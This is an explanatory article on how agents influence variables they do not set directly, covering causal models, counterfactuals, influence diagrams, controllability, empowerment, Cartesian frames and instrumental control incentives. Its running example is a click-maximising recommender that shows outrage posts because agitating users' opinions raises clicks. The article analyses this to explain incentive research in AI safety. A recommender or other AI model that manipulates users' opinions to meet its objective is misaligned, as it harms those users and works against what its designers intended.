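# How agents influence variables they have no direct control over

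## Direct control, indirect influence and causal diagrams

An agent is a person, an organisation or a machine that chooses among options in pursuit of an objective. It directly controls only a few things. A driver controls the steering wheel and pedals, a shop controls its prices, and a recommender system (the software that picks what a social-media user sees next) controls the next post in the feed. The objective usually concerns something the agent can only influence indirectly, such as the arrival time, the year's profit or a click. The agent's choices affect these outcomes through chains of cause and effect. Because the chains run through other people, machines and markets, a choice nearly always changes more than the agent had in mind.

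A *decision variable*, or actuator, written D, is a quantity that the agent sets itself. The agent has *indirect influence* on a variable it does not set when it changes that variable through a chain of causes starting at D. A *mediator* is a variable partway along such a chain. The entry *Causal Models* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the tools for reasoning about these chains to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and counts the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the main influences since.

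### One post and one user

In this example, a recommender picks one post for one user. The post D is either a calm post or an outrage post. The user's opinion O then becomes either moderate or agitated, and U is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The post affects the opinion, and both affect the click. The set-up follows *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), in which a recommender maximises clicks although its designers do not want it to manipulate opinions to get them. The figures below are invented for illustration.

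| Post | Chance of agitation | Click rate if moderate | Click rate if agitated | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Outrage | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The last column is a weighted average. For calm posts it is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.32, and for outrage it is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.46. A recommender that maximises clicks will therefore choose outrage, for a gain of 0.14, even though moderate users click on outrage slightly less often than on calm posts. The gain is related to the users whom the post agitates, but working out how much of it comes from them requires some formal tools.

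### Functions, interventions and counterfactuals

A *structural causal model* is a set of functions, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The noise terms are the only source of randomness. For the posts, O = f_O(D, E_O) and U = f_U(D, O, E_U), where E_O and E_U are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. f_O returns "agitated" if E_O is below 0.1 after a calm post, or below 0.6 after outrage. f_U returns a click if E_U is below the click rate in the table. E_O represents the influences on this user's reaction that the model leaves out, such as temperament or a bad night's sleep.

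An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (if the gas is connected), the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob at 3 and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. If someone instead forces the flame to low, perhaps with kerosene and a match, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because an intervention can affect only the variables downstream of the one it sets.

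Under this definition, the agent need not be able to carry out the intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention is any suitable causal process from outside the system, and that it need not involve human action. So do(O = agitated) has a clear meaning in the posts model even though the recommender cannot set opinions directly. This intervention would give a click rate of 0.50 on calm posts and 0.60 on outrage.

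The *potential response* X_d is the value that X would take if the decision were d, with the noise unchanged. For a user with E_O = 0.3, O_calm is moderate and O_outrage is agitated, so the outcome depends on the post. A user with E_O = 0.05 ends up agitated after either post, and one with E_O = 0.8 stays moderate after either. Across the population, 10% of users become agitated whatever they see, 50% only after outrage, and 40% never.

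No experiment could establish those three percentages. Suppose instead that a user's reactions to the two posts are independent. Then 6% become agitated after either post, 54% only after outrage, 4% only after calm and 36% after neither. Randomised trials would still find that the probability of agitation is 0.1 after calm and 0.6 after outrage. But of the users who became agitated after the recommender showed them outrage, five in six would have stayed moderate after a calm post under the original model, and nine in ten under this one. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) makes the same point with two models of a garden sprinkler and the grass around it, which predict the same results for every intervention but differ on a counterfactual.

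Measuring how much of the recommender's gain passes through opinion requires a *nested counterfactual*, which feeds one potential response into another. Everitt and colleagues write it U_{O_d}, meaning the clicks on the default post if the user held the opinion they would have had after seeing post d. Suppose the default is calm and d is outrage. Then 60% of users are agitated but see a calm post, so expected clicks are 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.42. The shift in opinion alone raises expected clicks from 0.32 to 0.42.

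In the opposite mixture, the recommender shows the outrage post, but opinions stay as a calm post would have left them. Expected clicks are then 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.285, which is less than the 0.32 from showing a calm post. Outrage would therefore be a worse choice than calm for this recommender if it had no effect on opinion.

These mixtures go back to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). Pearl wanted a definition of an indirect effect that works in nonlinear models. Holding the mediator fixed while varying the cause isolates the direct effect, but the direct arrow has no variable on it that could be held fixed to isolate the indirect effect. Pearl instead kept the cause at its reference value and gave the mediator the value it would have had if the cause had taken its new value. In the posts example, this makes the natural indirect effect 0.10 (0.42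 − 0.32) and the natural direct effect −0.035 (0.285 − 0.32).

The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total of 0.14. The missing 0.075 comes from interaction, because agitation raises clicks more on an outrage post than on a calm one, so part of the gain occurs only when both the post and the agitation change. Some writers include the interaction in the indirect effect. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) defines the indirect effect with the new cause already in place, which here gives 0.46 − 0.285 = 0.175, and the two effects then sum to 0.14. Unless the model is linear, any claim about what share of an agent's influence passed through a mediator depends on such a convention.

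A more serious objection to nested counterfactuals is that they combine outcomes no experiment can observe together. The figure of 0.42 takes a user's opinion from a world where they saw outrage and the same user's click from a world where they saw something calm. Carey, reviewing the criticism, accepts that such "cross-world" quantities depend on assumptions that experimental data cannot test even in principle. In the posts model, the assumption is that E_O and E_U are independent. If the users whom outrage would agitate were also the ones who, once agitated, click most readily on calm posts, 0.42 could change even if every entry in the table stayed the same. According to the 2025 comparison of indirect effects, a weaker causal model gives only upper and lower bounds.

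Pearl defends these quantities by arguing that they answer practical questions, because people can sometimes disable a causal path without fixing any variable. For example, a firm that conceals a decision from a competitor wants to know what the decision would yield without the competitor's reaction. Likewise, 0.285 is a forecast of what outrage would yield if something stopped it from affecting opinion. The forecast is useful, but it still depends on the untestable assumption.

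### Paths, and correlation without influence

A causal graph has an arrow into each variable from each argument of its function. For the posts, the arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U. A *directed path* is a sequence of arrows that all point the same way, and the descendants of D are the variables reachable from D along such paths.

An agent can influence X through D only if a directed path runs from D to X. When we change D and recompute the model in order, the change first reaches the functions that take D as an argument. Their outputs may change, which gives new inputs to the functions that depend on them, and so on. A variable with no directed path from D never receives a new input, and its noise stays the same, so its value does too. Everitt and colleagues rely on a lemma stating that, without such a path, X_d equals X for every decision d and every setting of the noise. This is stronger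 than a claim about averages because it holds for each individual user.

Correlation does not guarantee influence. In Carey's garden the sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when it is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on. If someone lays healthy turf instead, the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 50%. Turning the sprinkler on does raise the chance of healthy grass to 90%, so the influence runs only from the sprinkler to the grass, even though the correlation is symmetric.

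The same thing happens in a feed if the recommender has access to yesterday's opinion and shows outrage to exactly those users who were agitated then. Today's post is then perfectly correlated with yesterday's opinion. But the arrow runs from yesterday's opinion into D, so changing today's post would not change yesterday's opinion.

Without a directed path from one variable to another, the first cannot influence the second in any model with that graph. A path does not guarantee influence, however, because influence also depends on the model's functions. On the grill, there is a directed path from the knob to the meat, but if the igniter is not pressed, the flame is zero at every knob setting. Paths can also have opposing effects. Pearl retells the case of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis, so the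 two effects could in principle cancel.

This asymmetry makes graphs useful to people who know little else. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as normal that a learning agent lacks the full structural model and has to work from the assumptions in a causal diagram, which are compatible with many different models. But the graph has to be right. If a modeller leaves out a real arrow, the lemma can wrongly imply that the agent has no influence over a variable.

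### Adding the agent

A *causal influence diagram* adds goals to a causal graph by marking some nodes as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises. The rest are structure nodes, also called chance nodes. In the posts example, D is the decision node, O is a structure node and U is the utility node. Unlike other arrows, those into a decision represent what the agent can observe when it chooses, so yesterday's opinion would have an arrow into D in the variant above.

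A decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) therefore separates the graph, which has only the structure, from the model, which adds a probability distribution for every node except the decisions. If the other nodes have structural functions, adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals work as before.

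Decision analysts used influence diagrams to help people choose well long before Everitt, Carey and colleagues used them to predict what a trained system will do given its objective and its surroundings. This new use required the arrows to have a stricter causal meaning. In traditional diagrams, only the arrows downstream of a decision need to be causal, and even there the order of causes can be left vague. The 2021 paper presents two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from a variable X to the utility. If X does affect the utility, only that diagram correctly shows what the agent stands to gain by influencing X.

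A recent example of the formalism in use is *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which formalises the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Everitt and colleagues name several limits of the formalism: the graph doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, the modeller must already know the causal relationships, and diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

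### What counts as direct

The posts diagram has an arrow straight from post to opinion. A psychologist would put attention and emotion in between, and an engineer would add a server and a screen. All three diagrams are correct, because an arrow means only that no other variable *in the model* mediates the effect. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which variables the model includes. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) formally defines direct causes relative to a chosen set of variables, because one cannot hold fixed something outside that set.

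Redrawing a chain as a single arrow is a matter of substitution. Take X → Y → Z, with Y = f_Y(X, N_Y) and Z = f_Z(Y, N_Z), where the Ns are noise. Put the first function inside the second:

Z = f_Z(f_Y(X, N_Y), N_Z).

Removing Y combines its noise with the noise of Z and leaves the graph X → Z. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that any variable on which nobody intervenes can be removed in this way without changing what the model implies about the remaining variables. In the posts example, the same step removes opinion and leaves a single arrow from D to U, with expected clicks of 0.32 and 0.46.

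The smaller model is just as good for forecasting sales, but it is useless to anyone worried about manipulation because it no longer contains a variable for manipulation to act on. Removing Y can also change some numerical measures. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) works through this same chain and finds that one way of dividing up credit among causes gives X a different share once Y is removed. Reachability does not change. As long as D and X both stay in the model, removing the variables between them can shorten the path but cannot hide an influence of D on X.

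The decision variable is a modelling choice too. If moderators can replace a post before the user sees it, the recommender directly controls only its request to show a post, and the post on the screen is one step downstream of that request.

Philosophers of action have argued over the same boundary since the 1960s, when Arthur Danto introduced the term *basic action*. A basic action, such as raising an arm, is one that a person performs without doing something else as a means. Moving a stone by pushing it is nonbasic. *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* (Kelley, 2022) reports that, on Danto's early account, an action is nonbasic exactly when another of the agent's actions causes it. This account is very close to a causal diagram in which the basic action is at D and the nonbasic actions it causes are among D's descendants.

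Most later philosophers dropped the causal reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts Donald Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. For Davidson these are three descriptions of one action, and strictly "we never do more than move our bodies". Kelley partly revives Danto. If someone sneezes by looking up at the sun, she argues, the looking causes the sneeze, but the sneeze can still be an intentional action. She limits this to effects that are the agent's own movements. If someone tells a joke over the phone and a bystander happens to laugh, the joke causes the laugh, but the laugh is not the teller's action.

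An analysis of influence can leave this dispute open, because the burglar's state of alarm is downstream of the switch whether "alerting the burglar" names a second action or redescribes the first. However, Kelley's main example shows modellers that the variable that belongs at D depends on the agent as well as on how fine-grained the model is. In the example, a woman who has lost the normal use of her leg after a stroke kicks by means of a remote control. Most people control the movement of their legs about as directly as they control anything, but the movement of her leg is downstream of a button.

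### Can it, does it gain, does it anyway

"The recommender influences opinion" can mean several things, and much confusion about AI systems that "manipulate" people comes from running them together. For any variable X one can ask:

- Can the agent move X? This requires a directed path from D to X, and functions that do not cancel the effect along the way.
- Does it gain by moving X? This requires that the path continue from X to the utility, and that the agent's utility depend on the effect. Where this holds for an optimal agent, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on X.
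- Does it move X anyway? The best policy may shift X whether or not the shift is of any use. Where every optimal policy moves X away from its baseline, there is an *impact incentive*.

In the posts example, the answer to all three questions is yes for opinion. The recommender can raise the chance of agitation from 0.1 to 0.6, the nested counterfactual shows a gain from doing so, and a recommender that maximises clicks does raise it.

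Suppose we delete the arrow from opinion to clicks, and let users click on calm posts at a rate of 0.32 and on outrage posts at 0.46 whatever their opinion. The recommender still chooses outrage, and agitation still rises from 0.1 to 0.6, but the agitation is now a by-product from which the recommender gains nothing. Someone who saw only the click total and the agitation rate for each post could not tell this recommender from the original one. To tell them apart, one would have to break down the clicks by opinion, or change opinion by some other means and watch the clicks.

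Both recommenders would also affect other variables. If agitated users quarrel more with their families, quarrels are downstream of the post in both versions, so both recommenders cause them. Neither gains by doing so, because no arrow leads from the quarrels back to clicks.

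## How far influence can reach from a few actuators

A directed path from D to X means that the agent may be able to move X, but it does not show how far or how accurately, or whether the agent can do so without also changing other variables. These questions are studied in control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with steering changing systems through their inputs. Its central concept is *controllability*. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) uses the engineer Rudolf Kalman's definition, in which a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any starting state to any chosen end state in finite time.

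### Kalman's rank test

Write the state of the system as a list x of N variables and the agent's input as u. In a linear system, each step follows the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where the matrix A holds the strength with which each variable affects the others, and B shows which variables the input enters directly. If the system starts at zero, its state is B u(0) after one step and AB u(0) + B u(1) after two. A third step adds a term in A²B, and so on. The agent chooses the weights u(0), u(1) and so on, but the columns of B, AB, A²B and the rest fix the directions in which it can push. Powers of A from the Nth upwards add no new directions, so it is enough to check the matrix

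C = [B, AB, …, A^(N−1)B].

The rank of C is the number of independent directions among its columns. If the rank is N, the system is controllable. If it is lower, the inputs can only move the system within a line, a plane or some other restricted set of states.

Take a puck on frictionless ice. A force u changes its velocity v, and the velocity changes its position p:

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t), p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t).

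With the state written as (p, v), B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). These point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the agent can control both variables with one input, even though force does not affect position directly. From rest at zero, two pushes give p = u(0) and v = u(0) + u(1). To move the puck one unit and stop it there, the agent pushes with force 1 and then with force −1. The agent can also reach states that it cannot hold. For example, it can bring the puck to position 1 with velocity 5, but one step later the puck will be at position 6.

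Now take two identical tanks that each keep 90% of their water from one step to the next, with one valve that adds u litres to each (or drains them if u is negative). B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9), which is the same direction, so the rank is 1. The agent can raise or lower the two levels together. But subtracting one tank's equation from the other's cancels u, so the difference between the levels shrinks by 10% a step whatever the agent does.

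The agent influences both tanks through directed paths from the valve, but it cannot set their levels separately. Liu and Barabási describe the same obstacle in a star-shaped network, where an input drives a hub that drives several leaves. The leaves always move in proportion to one another.

### Sideways by going forwards and back

The rank test applies to linear systems. In a nonlinear system, the effect of one input can depend on how another has already changed the system, so a sequence of moves can produce a change that no single move could. Parallel parking is the standard example. A car's rear wheels roll but do not slide, so it cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways by steering while moving backward and forward.

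Suppose the car's tightest turn has a radius of 5 metres. The driver goes forward on a left-hand arc until the car has turned 30 degrees, then forward on a right-hand arc until it faces its original direction again. The car is now 5 metres ahead of where it started and 1.34 metres to the left. The driver then reverses 5 metres in a straight line, which leaves the car directly beside its starting position. Smaller manoeuvres are less efficient. With arcs of 10 degrees, a third of the turning, the same sequence shifts the car only 15 centimetres sideways, about a ninth as far.

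A constraint like this, which restricts the car's velocities but not the positions it can eventually reach, is called *nonholonomic*. Control theorists look for the extra directions with the *Lie bracket*, which measures the displacement left over after making two small motions in turn and then undoing them in the same order.

The usual linear approximation of a system near its present state can understate an agent's reach. A car's sideways speed is its speed times the sine of its heading. For a stationary car pointing straight ahead, both factors are zero, so near that state the sideways speed is a product of two small quantities, which a linear approximation drops. The rank test then wrongly implies that the car can never move sideways. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, note that nonlinear systems can be fully controllable when their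 linear approximations are not. So a failed rank test on a linear approximation is weak evidence that something lies beyond an agent's reach.

### How many nodes must an agent drive?

For a cell or a social network, nobody knows the link strengths, which are the numbers in A. At best, researchers have a map of which variables affect which. In the 1970s C.-T. Lin showed that the map alone is often enough to tell whether a network is controllable. A network is *structurally controllable* if some choice of link strengths passes the rank test. Almost every other choice then passes too, and the exceptions require exact coincidences among the strengths.

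*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) gives a way to count the *driver nodes*, the nodes that need separate input signals if the agent is to control the whole network. The method is to find the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. Each node that no link in this set points to needs its own signal. In a chain of four nodes, all three links belong to the set, so the agent only needs to drive the first node. In a star whose hub links to three leaves, all the links start at the hub, so the set can contain only one of them. No link in the set points to the hub or the other two leaves, so the agent needs three signals.

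Liu and colleagues applied the method to real networks and found that gene regulatory networks needed separate signals for about 80% of their nodes, and one yeast network for 96.5%. Some social networks needed very few signals, and one 77-node network of ties within an organisation needed only one. The nodes that received these signals, called driver nodes, tended not to be the hubs. The number of driver nodes depended mainly on how many links each node had. It changed little when the researchers rewired the networks at random but kept those counts fixed.

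These percentages depend heavily on whether the model gives each node a link to itself. A node has such a link if its next value depends on its present one, as the water level in a tank does. If every node has one, the self-links can serve as the matching set, and no node is left unmatched. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, argue that this holds for most if not all real networks, so one input is enough. But *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that this one signal may have to be wired into every node, which would require an actuator at each.

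If the tanks' leak rates can vary independently, one valve that feeds both makes them structurally controllable. Two identical tanks are one of Lin's coincidences, but designers build identical parts on purpose, so such coincidences may be common in engineered systems. In biology, relying on the map alone can lead to other errors. Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested models of fruit-fly segmentation, the yeast cell cycle and flower development, in which each variable is either on or off. Methods that used only the map sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the number of variables an agent would need to control.

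### Energy and precision

Suppose one tank keeps 90% of its water each step and the other keeps 80%. The rank is now 2, so the agent can put one litre in the first tank and leave the second empty, but it must add 10 litres to each tank and, a step later, drain 8 litres from each. If the second tank keeps 89%, the agent must add 100 litres to each and then drain 89. The rank test gives the same result in both cases, and would do so even if the fractions the tanks keep differed by a billionth.

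Control theorists measure this effort as *control energy*, the sum of the squared inputs. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives the example of a chain in which each node sends half its value to the next and the agent drives only the first. The chain passes the rank test at any length n, but setting the last node to 1 takes an input of 2^(n−1), which is an energy of 2^(2n−2). That energy is about 262,000 for ten nodes and 275 billion for twenty.

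If each node in a long chain passed on its full value, an input of 1 would be enough at any length. However, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the exponential growth in energy holds generally for stable networks with symmetric links and a fixed number of driven nodes. If the number of driven nodes grows in proportion to the network, the energy can stay constant in some networks. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists the energy required as a separate question from which variables to actuate.

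Sun and Motter found a related problem with precision. They generated random networks that one input could control in theory, computed the inputs that would reach a target with the least energy, and checked whether the result landed within a millionth of it. The success rate stayed at zero until they drove around 20% of the nodes, then rose steeply to nearly one as they drove more. More precise arithmetic helped little, because the precision required grows exponentially as the number of driven nodes falls.

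The routes were also extremely indirect. With 15% of nodes driven, the average path to a target 0.01 units away was about 100,000 units long. The puck example shows why detours are necessary. If the puck is gliding forwards and the agent wants it slightly further back, it will keep moving forwards until the agent reverses its velocity. In a network, many variables may need such a reversal before they can move the right way. A real system may well break on such a long path, or leave the range in which the linear model holds.

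These simulations used linear networks with random links, so the 20% figure may not hold for other systems. They still undermine the hope that a few well-placed actuators can control a large system. An agent with few actuators may strongly influence some combinations of variables, but it cannot set every variable as it likes.

### Empowerment

The rank test gives only a yes or a no. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a graded measure, *empowerment*, which treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the messages sent and the later state is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

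E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S is the later state, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that observing S reveals about A. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the original version of empowerment as using a sequence of n actions fixed in advance and the state at the end. Empowerment is zero if the actions change nothing. It is log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains.

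Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, and a remote bit copies the choice with a 10% chance of error. Choosing 0 and 1 equally often maximises the information. The bit is then also 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knows the action is still unsure whether an error occurred, and that uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the agent's empowerment over the remote bit. Empowerment would be zero at an error rate of 50%. It would be a full bit at 100%, because the agent could reliably set the remote bit by sending the opposite of the value it wants.

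Noise accumulates along a chain. If a second bit copies the first, again with 10% errors, it differs from the action 18% of the time and the agent has 0.32 bits of empowerment over it. After ten such copies, about 0.008 bits remain. The directed path is still intact, but the agent's choice has almost no effect on the last bit's probabilities.

Empowerment also accounts for how strong an input control requires. For continuous variables, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's sensor and limits the power of its inputs, since without noise the channel capacity would be infinite. In the halving chain with ten nodes, an average squared input of 1, and sensor noise of variance 1, the agent's empowerment over the last node is ½ log₂(1 + 2^−18), or about three millionths of a bit, even though the chain passes Kalman's test.

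The maximum over p(a) describes what the agent could do rather than what it will do. *Goal Revelation* applies the measure to a human working alongside a robot, and uses the maximising behaviour only to score a situation. A person with a light switch has the same empowerment over the lamp whether or not they ever use the switch.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the remote bit copies the agent's action or inverts it. If the agent can't see the coin, the bit is 1 half the time whichever action the agent takes, so its empowerment is zero. If the agent sees the coin before acting, it can set the bit to either value, so its empowerment is one bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls the first general empowerment and the second context-dependent empowerment.

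The measure also depends on the choice of S. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, takes S to be the agent's own later sensor readings, so the measure covers only effects that the agent can perceive. Under this version, Davidson's man at the light switch has no empowerment over the burglar he unknowingly alerts. For studying side effects, it is better to take S to be the variable of concern, whether or not the agent senses it. Even then, the measure weights all bits equally, so one bit of empowerment over a lamp counts the same as one bit over a floodgate.

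### Cartesian frames

In *Cartesian Frames* (2020), Scott Garrabrant proposed a stricter notion of what an agent can bring about. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of option and environment. One can draw it as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. A property of the world is a set S of possible worlds. The agent can *ensure* S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and can *prevent* S if at least one row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* S if it can do both.

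Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a later paper with the same title, use the example of a driver choosing a route:

| Route | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Late, no view | On time, no view | On time, view |
| Highway | On time, no view | On time, no view | On time, no view |

The driver can ensure that she arrives on time by taking the highway, but she cannot prevent it, because both routes get her there on time when the weather is good. She can prevent herself from getting a view but cannot ensure that she gets one. Control requires being able to do both, so she controls neither outcome. If she then discovers a country road with a view in all weathers, she controls whether she gets a view. Adding rows (options for the agent) can only increase what an agent controls, while adding columns (possible states of the environment) can only reduce it.

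The definition does not require the property to be close to the agent's body. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats facts downstream of an agent's outputs the same way as the outputs themselves, so there is no need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words. This avoids the dispute over basic actions, but it requires that the agent be able to guarantee the property.

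Adding a single environment can remove all of an agent's control. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and controls whether it does. He then adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent cannot prevent any property that includes this world or ensure any property that excludes it, and therefore controls nothing. Garrabrant's remedy is to delete the meteor column and say explicitly that the agent has control *assuming* no meteor.

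Ordinary noise has the same effect. For the remote bit with 10% errors, one column represents a correct copy and another an error. Each row contains a 0 and a 1, so the agent can neither ensure that the bit is 1 nor prevent it. This remains true even if the error rate falls to one in a billion, because the columns have no probabilities attached. Almost every real outcome fails in some environment, so an agent can ensure or prevent few of them unless one leaves out the unlikely environments.

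*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) relaxes the requirement. It calls a property *manageable* if the agent can make it hold with a set level of certainty, given how other agents behave. Extending the idea to random errors would make the remote bit manageable at any threshold up to 90%. But someone has to judge where to set the threshold, which the original definition does not require.

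### The measures compared

The next table applies the three measures to cases from above. The chain has the same limited input and noisy sensor as the empowerment example, but the rank test uses neither.

| What the agent tries to steer | Rank test | Empowerment | Control in a Cartesian frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between identical tanks | Fails | 0 bits | No |
| Last of ten halving nodes | Passes | 0.000003 bits | No |
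| Remote bit with 10% errors | Does not apply | 0.53 bits | No |
| Remote bit with a hidden coin | Does not apply | 0 bits | No |
| Remote bit with a visible coin | Does not apply | 1 bit | Yes |

The rank test counts any influence an agent would have with unlimited inputs and perfect precision, so it can greatly overstate what a real agent can do. Cartesian frames count only what an agent can guarantee, so they suit questions about what it can promise. They are a poor basis for reassurance that an agent lacks influence, because they treat the bit with 10% errors as outside the agent's control even though the agent still decides which value it will probably have. Empowerment comes closest to the everyday idea of having a lot of influence or a little, as long as the modeller chooses S well.

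An agent with zero empowerment can still have influence in the sense of potential responses. With the hidden coin, the bit has the same odds after either action. But the bit would match the action if the coin is set to copy, and would be the opposite if the coin is set to invert. The agent's choice therefore affects the bit every time, though nobody could detect this from a record of actions and outcomes that leaves out the coin.

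## When influencing a variable serves the agent's goal

Empowerment and the rank test measure only an agent's ability to move a variable. Predicting what the agent will do also requires knowing which variables it would benefit from moving. Decision analysts had a way to measure roughly this benefit long before anyone applied it to AI systems.

### Value of control

The *value of control* of a variable X is the extra utility the agent could get if it were allowed to set X itself:

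VoC(X) = max over π and g of E_π[U_g] − max over π of E_π[U].

Here π is a policy and E_π is the average under that policy. The function g is any function that could replace the one that normally computes X from its direct causes, and U_g is the utility after the replacement. In the posts example, a recommender that could set opinion directly would make every user agitated and then show outrage posts. This would raise expected clicks from 0.46 to 0.60, so the value of control is 0.14.

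In 2019 Everitt and colleagues proposed treating a positive value of control as an incentive, and gave a graphical test for it. A variable can have value of control only if a directed path runs from it to the utility after the modeller deletes the arrows into the decision from useless observations. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives an example that shows why the deletion is needed. Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after checking the weather forecast and noticing whether the newspaper has arrived. A path runs from the newspaper through the sprinkler to the grass, because he could base his decision on whether the newspaper has arrived. But its arrival tells him nothing useful about watering, so he would gain nothing by controlling it. He would gain from controlling the weather, and from controlling the forecast to make it more accurate.

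Value of control is a flawed predictor of behaviour because it includes variables the agent can't influence, such as the weather in Mr Jones's case. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to bring that about. By the 2019 definition, the program has an incentive on the resignation, so the definition overstates the incentives that shape what the program does.

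### The instrumental control incentive

The replacement that Carey and colleagues proposed counts only influence that runs through the agent's own decision. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there are a decision context pa_D that occurs with positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D].

The context pa_D is what the agent observes when it chooses. U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual, the utility if X took the value it would have under decision d while the agent's actual decision still affected the utility by every other route. The right-hand side is the utility with nothing altered. The paper by Everitt and colleagues (2021), which gave the incentive its present name, has the same inequality but leaves the choice of d implicit. The 2020 version makes clear that one suitable d is enough.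 This d must differ from the decision the policy already makes, or the two sides would be equal.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the test as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to influence X.

In the posts example, the recommender observes nothing, so there is only one context, and the only optimal policy is to show outrage. The alternative d is to show a calm post. If the recommender shows outrage but users' opinions are what they would be after a calm post, expected clicks per user fall by 0.175, from 0.46 to 0.285. The recommender therefore has an incentive to influence opinion.

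That loss is Pearl's natural indirect effect, E[Y | x*, Z_x] − E[Y | x*], for the change from outrage (x*) to calm (x), with opinion as the mediator Z and clicks as the outcome Y. It is −0.175 rather than the earlier 0.10 because an incentive is measured against the optimal policy, which here is outrage. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For the change from outrage to calm, this gives −0.175 − (−0.035) = −0.14, which matches the total effect.

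Today's post cannot change the opinion a user held before seeing it, even though the recommender would gain if everyone arrived agitated. Suppose that 10% of users arrive agitated and stay that way whatever they see. The rest arrive moderate, stay moderate after a calm post, and become agitated with probability 5/9 after outrage. These numbers reproduce the earlier table, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.6. The table below compares the user's prior opinion with three other variables, including the family quarrels that agitation causes.

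| Variable | Value of control | Loss if the variable behaved as after a calm post | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | 0.14 | 0 | No |
| Opinion after the post | 0.14 | 0.175 | Yes |
| Click | 0.54 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Family quarrels | 0 | 0 | No |

The agent has an incentive to influence the click because the click is its utility. The agent would lose less utility if the click were what it would have been after a calm post than if only the user's opinion were, because the click would then also benefit from the calm post's greater direct appeal to moderate users.

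### Reading the incentive off the graph

We can rule out an incentive from the graph alone, without any of these numbers. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path from D to a utility node passes through X or ends at X.

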